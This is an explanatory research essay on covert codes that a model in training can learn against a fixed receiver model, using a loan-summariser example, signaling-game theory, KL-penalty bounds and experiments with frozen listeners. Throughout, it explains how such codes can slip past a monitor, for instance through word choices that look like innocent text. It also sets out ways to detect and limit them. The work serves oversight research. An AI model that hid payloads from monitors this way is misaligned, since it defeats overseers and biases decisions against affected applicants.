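# Hidden Codes Between a Model in Training and a Fixed Receiver Model

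## What it means to signal covertly to a model that does not change

A language model, a program that produces text, can learn to pass information to another model through small regularities in how it writes, even if the other model does not change. For example, a lender might use two models to process loan applications. One, still in training, condenses each application into a short summary. The other reads only the summary and outputs "accept" or "reject". This deciding model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, stay fixed. A program compares each decision with a stored correct answer and rewards the summariser if they match.

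The example comes from an environment that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues built at Google DeepMind for *MONA* (2025), though in their main experiment a single model both wrote the summary and made the decision. They generated synthetic applications and deliberately skewed the stored answers so that the answer was "accept" for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. The lender does not want nationality to count, so another model reads each summary and lowers the reward if the text mentions or hints at it. The summariser therefore receives a fact that would improve its score if the decision reflected it, but it loses reward for writing that fact down.

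Suppose the applicant is a teacher, and the summariser can call her job "steady" or "stable". Both words are true and neither has anything to do with Wales. But the deciding model's particular weights might lead it to accept 52 times in 100 after "steady" and 49 times in 100 after "stable" (the figures are invented). During training the summariser writes thousands of summaries, and its choice of word varies partly by chance. For Welsh applicants, summaries with "steady" are rewarded slightly more often, so training makes "steady" slightly more likely. For English applicants the summariser is rewarded for rejections, so training makes "stable" more likely. After enough rounds, the word correlates with nationality, and the deciding model accepts Welsh applicants slightly more often than English ones. A three-point difference would not change many loan decisions, but several dozen such word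 choices, all favouring the same group, might.

The summariser is the *sender*, the model in training that writes the messages, and the deciding model is the *fixed receiver*. Nationality is the *payload*, the information that the sender passes on without stating it openly. A *monitor* is any person or model that reads the messages looking for hidden content. A *code* is a regular link between payloads and features of messages that changes what the receiver does. If the receiver treats "steady" and "stable" alike, the sender's choice between them is a habit of style rather than a code. Researchers who study learned communication say that a receiver shows *positive listening* when its actions change because of the message it gets.

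A sender can hide a code in how a message is worded or in what it says. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates the two by imagining a perfect paraphraser, which rewrites a message without changing its meaning and never sees the payload. Such a paraphraser would remove the difference between "steady" and "stable", so a code based on that difference uses the *wording channel*. The sender could also use the *meaning channel*, for example by remarking, only for English applicants, that the application contains no credit history. The remark is true of every applicant in the dataset, and a perfect paraphrase would keep it. Tone doesn't fit neatly into either channel, since a phrase such as "needs careful consideration" is both a stylistic choice and a piece of advice.

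### Reinforcement learning, the KL penalty and Lewis's game

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure turns the result into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Farquhar and colleagues explain that the algorithm is usually designed to find the behaviour with the highest expected sum of present and future rewards. Future rewards connect the summariser to the receiver because, apart from the monitor's penalty, a summary gets no reward until the receiver has decided. The algorithm can work from the receiver's decisions alone, without access to its internals. The reward for a decision is the same whether the summary led to it through a clearer account of the applicant's finances or through an adjective that happened to sway the receiver.

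Training on reward alone tends to damage a model's language, so developers often add a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty compares the model in training with a reference model, usually a copy saved before training began, and grows as their probabilities for the next word move apart. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, added such a term because training on reward was making an image-captioning model lose its knowledge of English. The penalty discourages departures from the reference model but doesn't forbid them. It is large for gibberish, which is very improbable under the reference model, and small for a preference for "steady" over "stable", two words that the reference model might produce about equally often.

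The philosopher David Lewis described the signaling game in his 1969 book *Convention*. As *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarizes it, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver who sees only the signal acts, and both want the action to fit the state. With two states, two signals and two actions, the players succeed if the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the right action. Either signal can stand for either state, and Lewis considered this arbitrariness a mark of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his full definition, under which everyone conforms to a regularity, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and all of this is common knowledge.

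A fixed receiver meets almost none of those conditions, since it has no expectations about this particular sender, but that alone does not rule out a code. *Communication and Representation* (2020) recounts how the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped Lewis's assumptions of common knowledge and rational choice and showed that natural selection can still produce signaling. However, fixing the receiver removes most of the code's arbitrariness. Two players who both learn could settle on "steady" for rejection as easily as for acceptance, but a sender facing fixed weights can only find pairings to which those weights already respond. Whether a code is available therefore depends heavily on the receiver's sensitivities before the sender's training began.

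### Drift, public codes, private codes and steganography

Odd text in a pipeline may be semantic drift, a public encoding, a private encoding, or steganography. These can occur together, but they raise different concerns.

*Semantic drift* is the movement of a sender's messages away from ordinary meaning while its training partner still understands them. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) describes it as utterances that satisfy the listener but depart from the meanings and conventions of natural language. In the loan pipeline, the summariser might begin to write "teacher" for anyone with a secure job, such as a cook, because that word gets a better result from the receiver. The word doesn't signal nationality, and anyone who compares the summary with the application can see the error. Lazaridou and colleagues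 use the term more narrowly, for a loss of fit between a message and the thing it describes, as when their speaker used "tree" for the ground. They call broken grammar structural drift. Their third category, pragmatic drift, covers messages that a human understands differently from the way the speaker intends, though the English may be perfectly good.

With a *public encoding*, the sender transmits a covert message that any capable model picks up. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses tone as its example, with summaries that sound warm for Welsh applicants and doubtful for English ones. A different receiver model would respond the same way, because nearly all language models treat a doubtful summary as a reason to reject. The receiver picks up the recommendation but may not detect that it is based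 on nationality. A monitor that searches each summary for references to nationality may also find nothing, since one cautious summary looks like ordinary prudence. The pattern appears only when somebody compares summaries of Welsh and English applicants with the same finances.

A *private encoding* works only on particular receivers. Suppose that the lender's model, through some quirk of its weights, accepts more often when the summary lists education before employment, and other models do not. A sender that chooses the order by nationality then has a code that only the lender's model responds to. Lazaridou and colleagues describe a private code in fluent English, from a game in which a listener had to pick one of two pictures. The speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A human could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. Speaker and listener had trained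 together and could develop a private code from nothing, whereas a sender with a fixed receiver has to stumble on a quirk that the receiver already has.

Researchers can test whether a code is public or private by showing the same messages to a *held-out receiver*, a model for the same task that played no part in the sender's training. Anwar and colleagues quantify a similar comparison with the *steganographic gap*, which is how much more a message helps the receiver on a chosen task than it helps a comparison model without access to the code. The gap should be about zero for a public code.

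*Steganography* in its classical sense means hiding that a message exists. In the standard example, from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Scrambled text would keep the plan private, but the warden would see that they were hiding something, so their letters must pass for ordinary ones. Formally, the messages must be statistically indistinguishable from innocent messages. The loan summariser would meet that standard if it used "steady" and "stable" exactly as often overall as an honest summariser does, but chose which applicants got each word by nationality. A monitor that saw only the summaries could not detect the code. An auditor who also had the applications could detect it by sorting the summaries by nationality and counting how often each word appeared.

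Researchers disagree about what counts as steganography. Farquhar and colleagues use the term when a summariser conveys nationality through tone, because the monitor misses it. Anwar and colleagues do not apply it to a similar tone code, because a comparison model can use the code as well as the receiver can. They also point out that "hidden" has no meaning without a baseline, which may be a distribution of innocent text or a particular reader. Both usages are coherent, but someone checking a loan pipeline should not be reassured that a code falls outside the narrower definition, because a public code that turns English applicants away harms them as much as a private one would.

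### Whether one-sided learning is collusion

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "collusion", which in competition law means rivals secretly acting together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies it to any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, but grants that no universal definition exists and that intent is hard to ascribe to simple systems. In that broad sense, the loan pipeline qualifies. The lender split the work between two models so that the one deciding would not know the applicant's nationality, yet together they get past the monitor between them and produce decisions that depend on nationality. One of the models never learned anything, but this leaves the lender no better off. Some economists also define collusion by its outcome. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the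 competitive level, however the sellers' algorithms arrived at them.

Pricing theorists also dispute whether a nearly one-sided case counts as collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same good. One commits to a standard learning algorithm, and the other then chooses whatever prices earn it the most against that algorithm, possibly a fixed spread of prices that never reacts. The paper proves that prices end up far above the competitive level and that both sellers profit, although neither threatens to punish the other for undercutting. Economists had usually treated such threats as essential to collusion, and the paper suggests widening the definition to include cases without them.

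In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) accepts the mathematics but rejects the term "collusion". He argues that only the seller who exploits the other's algorithm behaves non-competitively. The other learns the best response to the market it faces, as any good pricing algorithm would. In his view, collusion requires two complicit parties, each of which had a reasonable way to avoid colluding.

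Hartline's objection seems right for a strictly fixed receiver, and it applies with more force here than in his own case, where the innocent seller at least adapts and makes money. The loan receiver earns nothing, and it leaned towards "steady" before the sender wrote anything. Under a formal definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, reproduced in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), a change in joint behaviour is collusive when every colluder gains and every victim loses. The receiver has no natural equivalent of a gain, and crediting it with the sender's reward would simply assume the common interest in question.

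Calling this "collusion" affects how one reads the evidence. Denamganaï designed his test for pairs who share a secret, and holds that a positive result would incriminate both speaker and partner. When the partner is a fixed model that never had access to a secret, its reaction to wording shows that it is susceptible, and investigators should look for the cause in the sender's training. "Collusion" would become a fairer description if the lender later retrained the receiver on logs of these exchanges, because both sides would then be adapting to each other.

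### Where the arrangement occurs

Trained senders and fixed receivers meet in at least three kinds of system, none of which needs a developer with bad intentions.

A fixed judge may grade the sender's output, with the grade serving as reward. The loan monitor is one such judge. In the version by Farquhar and colleagues, an unchanging language model rates each summary from 0 (no reference to nationality) to 10, and the training program multiplies the rating by −0.1 and adds it to the reward. Training therefore pushes the sender to exploit what the judge misses as well as the decision-maker's biases. When the receiver is a judge, the hidden message can carry almost no information, because any phrasing that raises the grade is enough.

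Systems that must fit long documents into a limited space often use a fixed model to read the summaries. *Less Is More* (2025) trains a compressor whose summaries go to a frozen model along with a question, and the reward depends on the frozen model's answer, not on the summary itself. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summariser to condense an AI agent's past activity. Training masks parts of the record, a frozen model tries to reconstruct them from the summary and the remaining context, and the reward combines the quality of the reconstruction with a penalty for length. The designers want the summaries to convey as much information as possible, but the summaries could do so in a form that people cannot read, and the length penalty may make this more likely.

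In the third kind of system, a fixed agent takes advice. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains a small model to write guidance for each case a larger model handles, and computes the reward from the larger model's output. The developers can query the larger model but not alter it. They also intend the trained advisor to work with models other than its training partner, much as *SUMONE* discards its reconstructor after training and uses the summariser with other agents. Moving the advisor to a new receiver would make a private code lose its effect, and the drop in performance might reveal it, but a public code would still work.

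## Writing the pipeline down as a signaling game

A signaling game reduces the question of whether a summariser can convey nationality without the monitor detecting it to a few quantities. To model a real pipeline this way, an investigator lists what the sender knows, which messages it can send, how often the receiver takes each action after each message, how the training program computes the reward, and what the monitor sees. The table lists these for the loan pipeline and for a game small enough to work through by hand.

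| | Loan pipeline | Two-word example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The applicant's finances and nationality; nationality is the payload | A fair coin flip, which is the whole payload |
| Messages | Any summary of the permitted length | A sentence containing either "employment" or "job" |
| Receiver's actions | Accept or reject | Approve or refuse |
| Receiver's rule | Fixed, but unknown until somebody measures it | Approves 62% of the time after "employment" and 38% after "job" |
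| Sender's reward | A reward for matching the stored answer, minus the monitor's penalty | 1 for an approval on heads or a refusal on tails, otherwise 0 |
| What the monitor sees | The summary, perhaps also the application | The sentence, but not the coin |

The figures in the two-word example are invented for illustration. In each round, only the sender receives the result of the coin flip. The sender writes its sentence, the receiver reads it and approves or refuses at the rates in the table, and the training program gives the sender a reward of 1 or 0.

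If the sender ignores the coin, it succeeds half the time whatever it writes. For example, always writing "employment" produces an approval in 62% of rounds, which is right for 62% of heads but wrong for 62% of tails. If the sender instead writes "employment" on heads and "job" on tails, it succeeds 62% of the time on both, a gain of 12 percentage points.

An unfair coin makes the code less valuable. If heads came up 90% of the time, a sender that always wrote "employment" would succeed in 59.6% of rounds, and one using the code would still succeed in 62%, a gain of 2.4 points. In general, the code raises the success rate by 0.24 (the gap between the receiver's two approval rates) times the probability of the rarer side. A sender would therefore gain very little from encoding a trait that one applicant in a hundred has, although its choice of word would still change each of those applicants'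 chances of approval by 0.24.

### Two learners have to agree, but one only has to adapt

In Lewis's game, the receiver's rule is not given at the start. Lewis calls a pair of strategies a signaling system if the action always fits the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that the smallest version of the game, with two equally likely states, has exactly two signaling systems. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, traces this to a symmetry in which swapping the messages in both players' strategies leaves the payoffs the same. The game favours neither system, so the learners have to settle on one by chance.

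Skyrms uses urns to illustrate how they might do so. The sender has one urn for each state, containing balls for the two signals, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls for the two acts. The sender draws from the urn for the current state and sends the signal drawn. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act drawn. If the act fits the state, both add another ball of the colour they drew, which makes the same choice more likely next time. For the smallest game with a fair coin, Skyrms reports a proof that this process ends in a signaling system with probability one.

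Two learners can fail to develop a full code when the game has more states or the states are not equally likely. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, considers a game in which one state is much more probable than the other. The receiver may settle on the act that suits the common state, whatever the signal. The sender then gains nothing by varying its signals, and once the signals stop varying with the state, the receiver gains nothing by attending to them. Skyrms calls this a pooling equilibrium, and a population that starts near enough to a set of such equilibria can end up in it. With three equally likely states, populations can get stuck with a partial code in which one signal covers two states.

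The urn model becomes the two-word example if the receiver's urns never change. The "employment" urn holds 62 balls for approval and 38 for refusal, and the "job" urn holds the reverse. The sender faces two separate choices between the words, one for heads and one for tails, and each word has a fixed expected reward in each case. The sender's expected reward rises linearly with the probability of choosing the better word, so there is no mixture of the two words from which a small change in either direction would lower it. The receiver also can't learn to ignore the words. With the 90% coin, a receiver that was still learning might settle on always approving before any code had formed, but the fixed receiver still refuses 62% of the time after "job".

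Game theorists call the sender's optimal choice a best response. For each payload x, it is the message m that maximises

Σₐ ρ(a | m) r(x, a),

where ρ(a | m) is the probability that the receiver takes action a after message m, and r(x, a) is the reward for that action when the payload is x. Training the sender changes neither ρ nor r, so the best response exists before training begins. If the receiver approved more often after "job", the sender's best response would be to use "job" for heads. If the receiver approved at the same rate after both words, no amount of training could produce a code from them. The possible codes are already present in how the receiver reacts to wording, and an investigator can look for them there without knowing anything about the sender.

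From a best response, the investigator can learn what the sender could gain, but not whether training will find that response. The two-word sender has only two options for each side of the coin, while a summariser chooses among an enormous number of texts and each reward is one noisy observation about one of them.

### How much the word carries and how much gets through

In *Signals*, Skyrms distinguishes between the information a signal carries about the state and the information it carries about what the receiver will do. Both are as high as possible in a signaling system, but they can differ greatly when the receiver is fixed.

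The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-word example, anyone who knows the code and sees the word knows how the coin landed, so the word carries 1 bit, the full uncertainty of a fair coin. An approval is much weaker evidence. It raises the probability of heads from 50% to 62%, which leaves

−0.62 log₂ 0.62 − 0.38 log₂ 0.38 = 0.958 bits

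of uncertainty. The action therefore carries about 0.042 bits about the coin, and so does the word about the action.

An investigator can detect the code more easily by comparing the coin flips with the sender's words than with the receiver's decisions. The words will match the flips in all ten of ten rounds, which an honest sender would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The decisions will match in only about six of ten, which would be unsurprising even without a code. But the figure of 1 bit is a poor measure of harm, because it would be the same if the receiver approved 50.1% of the time after one word and 49.9% after the other.

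Suppose the monitor flags a coded sentence with probability p, and each flag reduces the sender's reward by c, where a correct decision earns 1. The code adds 0.12 to the expected reward but brings an expected penalty of pc, so the sender benefits only when pc is less than 0.12. If the penalty equals the reward for a correct decision, the sender loses by using the code when the monitor flags more than 12% of coded sentences. Skyrms's *Evolution of signalling systems* has the same kind of threshold, in a game where sending one of the two signals lowers the sender's payoff. A perfect code there raises success from 50% to 100%, so it survives until the average reduction per round reaches 0.5. The two-word code gains less because its receiver only partly responds to it, so a smaller penalty removes the incentive.

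The condition assumes that the monitor never flags an innocent sentence. If it flags uncoded sentences with probability p₀, the sender is penalized for those flags with or without a code, and the code benefits the sender when 0.12 exceeds (p − p₀)c. Because the coin is fair, the coding sender uses each word half the time, just like an honest sender that picks at random. For a monitor that only reads the text, p therefore equals p₀, and raising the penalty does not deter coding. The penalty can deter coding only if the monitor has other information, such as the coin flips or access to the receiver.

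### What a KL penalty allows

A KL penalty doesn't depend on anyone noticing the code. Suppose that the training program subtracts b times the KL divergence from the reward, and that the reference model writes each word half the time. If the sender writes the matching word with probability q, its objective is

0.38 + 0.24q − b[q ln 2q + (1 − q) ln 2(1 − q)].

The first two terms are the success rate and the bracket is the divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.24 = b ln(q/(1 − q)), and so

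q = 1/(1 + exp(−0.24/b)).

The table shows the result for three weights.

| Penalty weight b | Probability of the matching word | Success rate | Bits about the coin in the word | Bits about the coin in the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.560 | 0.514 | 0.010 | 0.0006 |

With b at 0.1 the sender keeps five sixths of the gain, and with b at 1 it keeps about an eighth. No finite b brings q down to exactly 50%. When the sender moves a small distance d away from 50%, it gains 0.24d, but the penalty is only about 2bd². The gain is larger when d is small enough, so the sender always benefits from some weak version of the code. A fine with a fixed chance of detection, by contrast, has no effect on the code up to a threshold, beyond which the sender does better without the code.

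The divergence in this example equals the number of bits in the word, once both are in the same units. A more general result lies behind that. The derivation below is an original one for this setting, though it uses only standard identities. Let X be the payload, M the message, and Z everything the reference model receives as input. The sender writes M with probability π(M | X, Z) and the reference model with probability π₀(M | Z). Let π̄(M | Z) be the sender's average over payloads, which is how its messages are distributed for a reader who knows Z but not X. Then

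ln [π(M | X, Z) / π₀(M | Z)] = ln [π(M | X, Z) / π̄(M | Z)] + ln [π̄(M | Z) / π₀(M | Z)].

Take the average of each term over payloads, inputs and messages. The left side becomes the expected KL divergence, which is what the training program penalises. The first term on the right becomes I(X; M | Z), the information that the message carries about the payload beyond what Z already reveals. The last term becomes another KL divergence, between the sender's average behaviour and the reference model, and a KL divergence is never negative. Therefore

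I(X; M | Z) ≤ expected KL divergence.

The limit also applies to the receiver's action, since a receiver that gets its information about the payload only from the message cannot extract more than the message contains.

In the two-word example, the sender's average is 50–50, the same as the reference model's, so the last term is zero and the bound is exact. In a real pipeline, the sender may also learn to write shorter sentences or put the income first for every applicant, which adds to the divergence without conveying any information about the payload. A large divergence is therefore not evidence of a code, though a tiny one still rules out a strong code.

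Reinforcement learning researchers have used the same inequality to make agents rely less on particular information. *InfoBot* (2019) proves that the information an agent's actions carry about its goal is at most the expected KL divergence between its internal representation and a default that ignores the goal. Penalizing this divergence makes the agent follow the default unless using the goal raises its reward by more than the penalty. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) explains more generally that the inputs withheld from the default policy determine which flow of information the penalty restricts.

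The limit can be loose for a long message, because the message's total KL divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each word. KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A 200-word summary that departs from the reference by only 0.05 nats per word has a total divergence of 10 nats, or about 14 bits, while encoding nationality in the loan pipeline takes at most one bit. The bound becomes useful when the total is well below one bit. For a fair-coin payload, Pinsker's inequality limits the sender's success rate to 50% plus the square root of half the divergence in nats, whichever receiver reads the message. A total of 0.01 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 7 percentage points.

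All of this requires that the reference model not receive the payload. Suppose it does, and it already writes "employment" on heads and "job" on tails. The sender can then copy it exactly, so the divergence is zero but the message still carries a full bit. The derivation fails at its last term, which now compares the sender's average with a distribution that changes with the coin and can therefore be negative.

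KL penalties ordinarily have this flaw because the reference model usually reads the same prompt as the sender, which in the loan pipeline includes nationality. The penalty then limits how far training changes the summaries, but not how much they reveal. It would limit both if the reference model wrote the same way for Welsh and English applicants, which a developer would have to check. It is safer to compute the reference probabilities from an application with nationality deleted. Even then, the bound covers only what the summary reveals beyond the redacted application. If the application still contains an address in Cardiff, the bound doesn't limit how much the summary reveals about nationality by passing on that hint. The sender isn't penalized for hints that the reference model would give in the same way, but it is penalized if it starts to encode the address differently.

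### When sender and receiver want different things

So far the receiver has had no interests of its own. Economists have mostly studied receivers that do, in work on cheap talk, where messages are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, supplied the standard model. In a common version, the sender knows a number and would like the receiver to act as if it were somewhat higher. The receiver knows about this bias and allows for it. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the number lies in. Messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

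*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for the case where the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and each side's loss is the square of its error. If the sender wants an action 0.1 higher than the receiver does, the formula allows at most two intervals, and the sender can credibly report only whether the number is below or above 0.3. If it wants an action 0.25 higher, it can credibly report nothing. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, each side does exactly as well in every equilibrium as it would if the messages were meaningless.

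A lender who objects to the use of nationality can still be harmed by a code, because the receiver is the fixed model and not the lender. If the lender made the decisions in the two-word example, wanted them to be independent of the coin, and had worked out the code, it would approve at the same rate after both words and the sender's gain would disappear. The fixed model keeps approving 62% of the time after "employment", however long the sender exploits it. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk assumes a receiver who cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding to messages, and that commitment makes more outcomes possible. A frozen language model is committed to a rule, but while a person would normally choose such a rule with the sender's incentives in mind, nobody chose the model's reaction to the word "employment".

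*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) gives the closest economic theory. Some of its receivers are credulous, meaning that they take messages literally or follow some other rule that does not anticipate the sender's strategy. The sender knows the rule and exploits it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender's bias is self-defeating because a rational receiver is not deceived on average. When some receivers are credulous, the sender inflates its claims and those receivers act on them. The leading example is financial analysts who recommend shares too favorably. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) also finds that messages are more informative when the receiver may be naive than when everyone is strategic. A conflict of interest need not reduce the information that messages carry, even though the resulting action is biased.

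Kartik and colleagues also show that credulous investors lose money on inflated recommendations even though sophisticated investors can work out the truth from them. In a fully rational market, a bank would have its own reasons to separate its research from its investment business. With credulous investors, it profits from the conflict of interest, so the authors see a case for regulators to require the separation. The loan sender is in much the same position. Nothing in its reward pushes it to give up a profitable code, so any correction has to come from the people who run the pipeline.

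The analogy is limited because messages in these models have literal meanings, and credulous investors go wrong by believing them. The two-word receiver only responds more strongly to one of two true words, without any false belief about the applicant.

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues, 2021) tests whether learning algorithms behave as the theory of strategic receivers predicts. It trains two small neural networks, a sender and a receiver, on a game in which the conflict between their interests can be adjusted. Each has a target on a circle, and the receiver's target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol, the receiver picks a point on the circle, and each player's loss depends on the distance between that point and its own target. Their interests are identical when the angle is 0° and exactly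 opposed when it is 180°. If the receiver learned nothing from the message, its choice would be off by 90° on average from each player's target, so average errors below 90° for both players show that the message conveyed information.

For each of seven angles, the researchers searched over 100 training configurations and averaged results over five random seeds. The players communicated at moderate levels of conflict, which earlier work had suggested they could not do without extra incentives. Their combined error grew with the conflict. At 120° information transfer was erratic and negligible, and at 180° the messages ended up uninformative. These results agree with Crawford and Sobel, although the networks never settled into a fixed equilibrium.

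A second experiment replaced the discrete symbols with a continuous number. More information appeared to get through, but at 120° and 150° the receiver performed almost perfectly while the sender did worse than if it had sent nothing. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this outcome manipulation, and reserve "communication" for exchanges in which both sides benefit. They warn that common measures of success, such as how strongly a message influences the other player's action, cannot distinguish manipulation from communication. A test for positive listening has the same limitation.

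The researchers also reproduced an earlier negotiation game in which two agents divide a pool of items. When neither agent could communicate, one took nearly everything. When they had a channel for revealing or masking their proposals, the weaker agent tried to reveal its own and the dominant agent masked everything. The two began to communicate once a rule change removed the dominant agent's advantage.

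In each of these experiments, conflict suppresses communication because a losing player can change its behaviour. Noukhovitch and colleagues remark that a receiver facing a static, deterministic sender could learn a perfect strategy for itself. A sender facing a static receiver has the same advantage. If the receiver turned each symbol into a fixed point on the circle, the sender would choose the symbol whose point lay nearest its own target. With enough symbols, the sender's error would be close to zero at any angle, including 180°, and the receiver would bear the whole loss from the conflict. The negative results for competing learners therefore offer little reassurance about a fixed receiver, and the sender's code would often count as manipulation by the researchers' definition.

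### The monitor as a second audience

The monitor reads the same message as the receiver, so the sender has two audiences, a situation economists have studied. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a sender who knows which of two states holds and two audiences who each choose between two actions. Let v₁ and v₂ be what the sender gains in each state when the first audience acts correctly, and let w₁ and w₂ be the same for the second audience. The sender can speak credibly to one audience in private only if both of that audience's values are at least zero. Speaking credibly in public requires only that the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ each be at least zero.

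A second audience can therefore help or hurt. A firm that wants high credit ratings and low wage demands cannot convince either its bond raters or its union alone, because each knows which way the firm would like to lie. The firm may be believable if it addresses both together, since a lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. In the opposite case, subversion, the presence of an audience that the sender wants to mislead makes honest communication with the other impossible. For example, someone writing a reference may be less frank if its subject will read it.

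A monitor is meant to be a subverting audience. Let v be the sender's gain from the code, 0.12 in both states, and let w be its penalty, −c. If the monitor understands everything the receiver responds to, the sender benefits from using the code only when 0.12 exceeds c, which is the earlier detection condition with p equal to 1. But Farrell and Gibbons assume that both audiences draw the same conclusion from a public message. A code that the monitor cannot read violates that assumption, and a lower p means a larger violation. As p approaches zero, the sender is in effect communicating privately with the receiver, even though the monitor sees the full text.

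A second receiver could also discourage the sender from using the code. Suppose every sentence also went to another model that approved 38% of the time after "employment" and 62% after "job". A sender rewarded equally for success with either model would average 50% whichever word it chose, so it would gain nothing from the code. This protection would fail if both receivers shared the same sensitivity.

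Evolutionary models deal more directly with messages that only some readers understand. Smaldino and colleagues study identity signals, which reveal whether someone belongs to a group, either overtly to everyone or covertly to people similar to the signaler. Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, argue that covert signals do better when discovery is harmful, when signalers are generous towards strangers, and when people have limited choice of partners. Van der Does, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks*, developed a way to detect overt and covert signals in tweets from before the 2020 US presidential election, and tested the theory's predictions in a behavioural experiment.

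The penalty for discovery, c, is the easiest element to carry over to the loan pipeline. A sender that writes "Welsh" openly will be caught almost every time, so a moderate penalty is enough to stop it. A covert wording with a low probability p of being caught can still be worth using at the same penalty. Raising c without raising p may therefore remove the open references but not the code.

Dunivin and Smaldino (2024), in *Dynamics of covert signaling*, let outsiders learn covert signals too, and found three possible outcomes, depending on the risk of detection and how severe its consequences are. Every signal may become a lasting convention, new signals may keep replacing those that outsiders have learned, or informative signals may never appear. If a monitor learned to penalise the choice between "employment" and "job", continued training could likewise push the sender towards another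 pair of words. With a fixed receiver, however, the replacement must use a difference in wording that already affects the receiver, because a frozen model, unlike a human group, cannot give meaning to a new phrase.

Because those sensitivities do not change, a monitor that has a copy of the receiver can test for them by taking a logged sentence, replacing "employment" with "job", and running both versions. If the copy reports probabilities, two queries reveal the 24-point gap. If it reports only decisions, detecting the gap at conventional error rates would take about 70 runs of each version, while the three-point gap between "steady" and "stable" in the earlier loan example would take about 4,400. This test shows that the receiver responds to the choice of word, and comparing the words with the coin flips would show whether the sender exploits that. Simmons's warden could not have run the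 first test, because he had only the letters and no copy of the second prisoner, so the two-word code would be hidden from him.

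## Training a speaker against a fixed listener and trying it on other listeners

A sender's best response to a fixed receiver exists before training begins, but training may not find it, and other receivers may not respond to it. Wang and colleagues ran the closest controlled experiment on both points, using small neural networks that play a reference game. The speaker (the sender) gets three images of coloured shapes, knows which one is the target, and writes a message of up to ten tokens (words or fragments of words). The listener (the fixed receiver) gets the images and the message and picks an image. Random guessing succeeds a third of the time.

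The researchers first trained listeners on accurate captions, such as "blue circle", and then froze them. Given a message u, a listener assigns each image t a probability

L(t | u) ∝ exp(f(iₜ) · g(u)),

where f and g are networks that turn the image iₜ and the message into lists of numbers, and the product is larger when the two lists match better. Training the speaker S then means lowering the loss

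−log L(t | û), with û drawn from S(u | I),

where I is the set of images and t is now the target. The loss is small when the frozen listener is confident of the right image, and nothing in it rewards ordinary English. The researchers also trained other listeners of the same design on different games and kept them out of the speaker's training, to serve as held-out receivers.

The experiments used two vocabularies. One had only the task's 15 tokens, and the other was the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, with about 51,000 tokens. The table gives averages over ten runs.

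| Vocabulary | Own listener, training games | Own listener, new games | Held-out listener, training games | Held-out listener, new games | Speaker's tokens that belong to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker succeeded in 94% of new games with its training listener, so it had not just memorised its training games. But a held-out listener did little better than guess. The speaker had found a private encoding, made almost entirely of tokens unrelated to shapes or colours. The small vocabulary reduced the problem, but even when every token was a task word, the speaker did ten points worse on new games with a held-out listener than with its training listener, although every listener had reached at least 92% on accurate captions.

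The speaker was trained to convey the target, not to hide anything, so the experiment tests whether training produces wording that only one receiver understands. Two features of the setup made such wording easy to find. First, training passed gradients, which indicate how to change each weight, back through the listener's network to the speaker, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the listener's choices. Second, the listeners had never seen most of the 51,000 tokens in training, so their weights for those tokens probably stayed near random starting values. Two listeners with different starting values would then react to these tokens in unrelated ways, which would explain why accuracy was so close to chance. A large language model has seen nearly all of its vocabulary many times, so the 36% is a poor forecast for such models.

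### Listeners that are confident about nonsense

Wang and colleagues attribute the speaker's nonsense strings to the listener's confidence. A listener trained only on captions of shapes should treat an unfamiliar string as uninformative and give each of the three images a probability of one third. If it is instead confident in the correct image, the speaker gets a low loss for a nonsense string.

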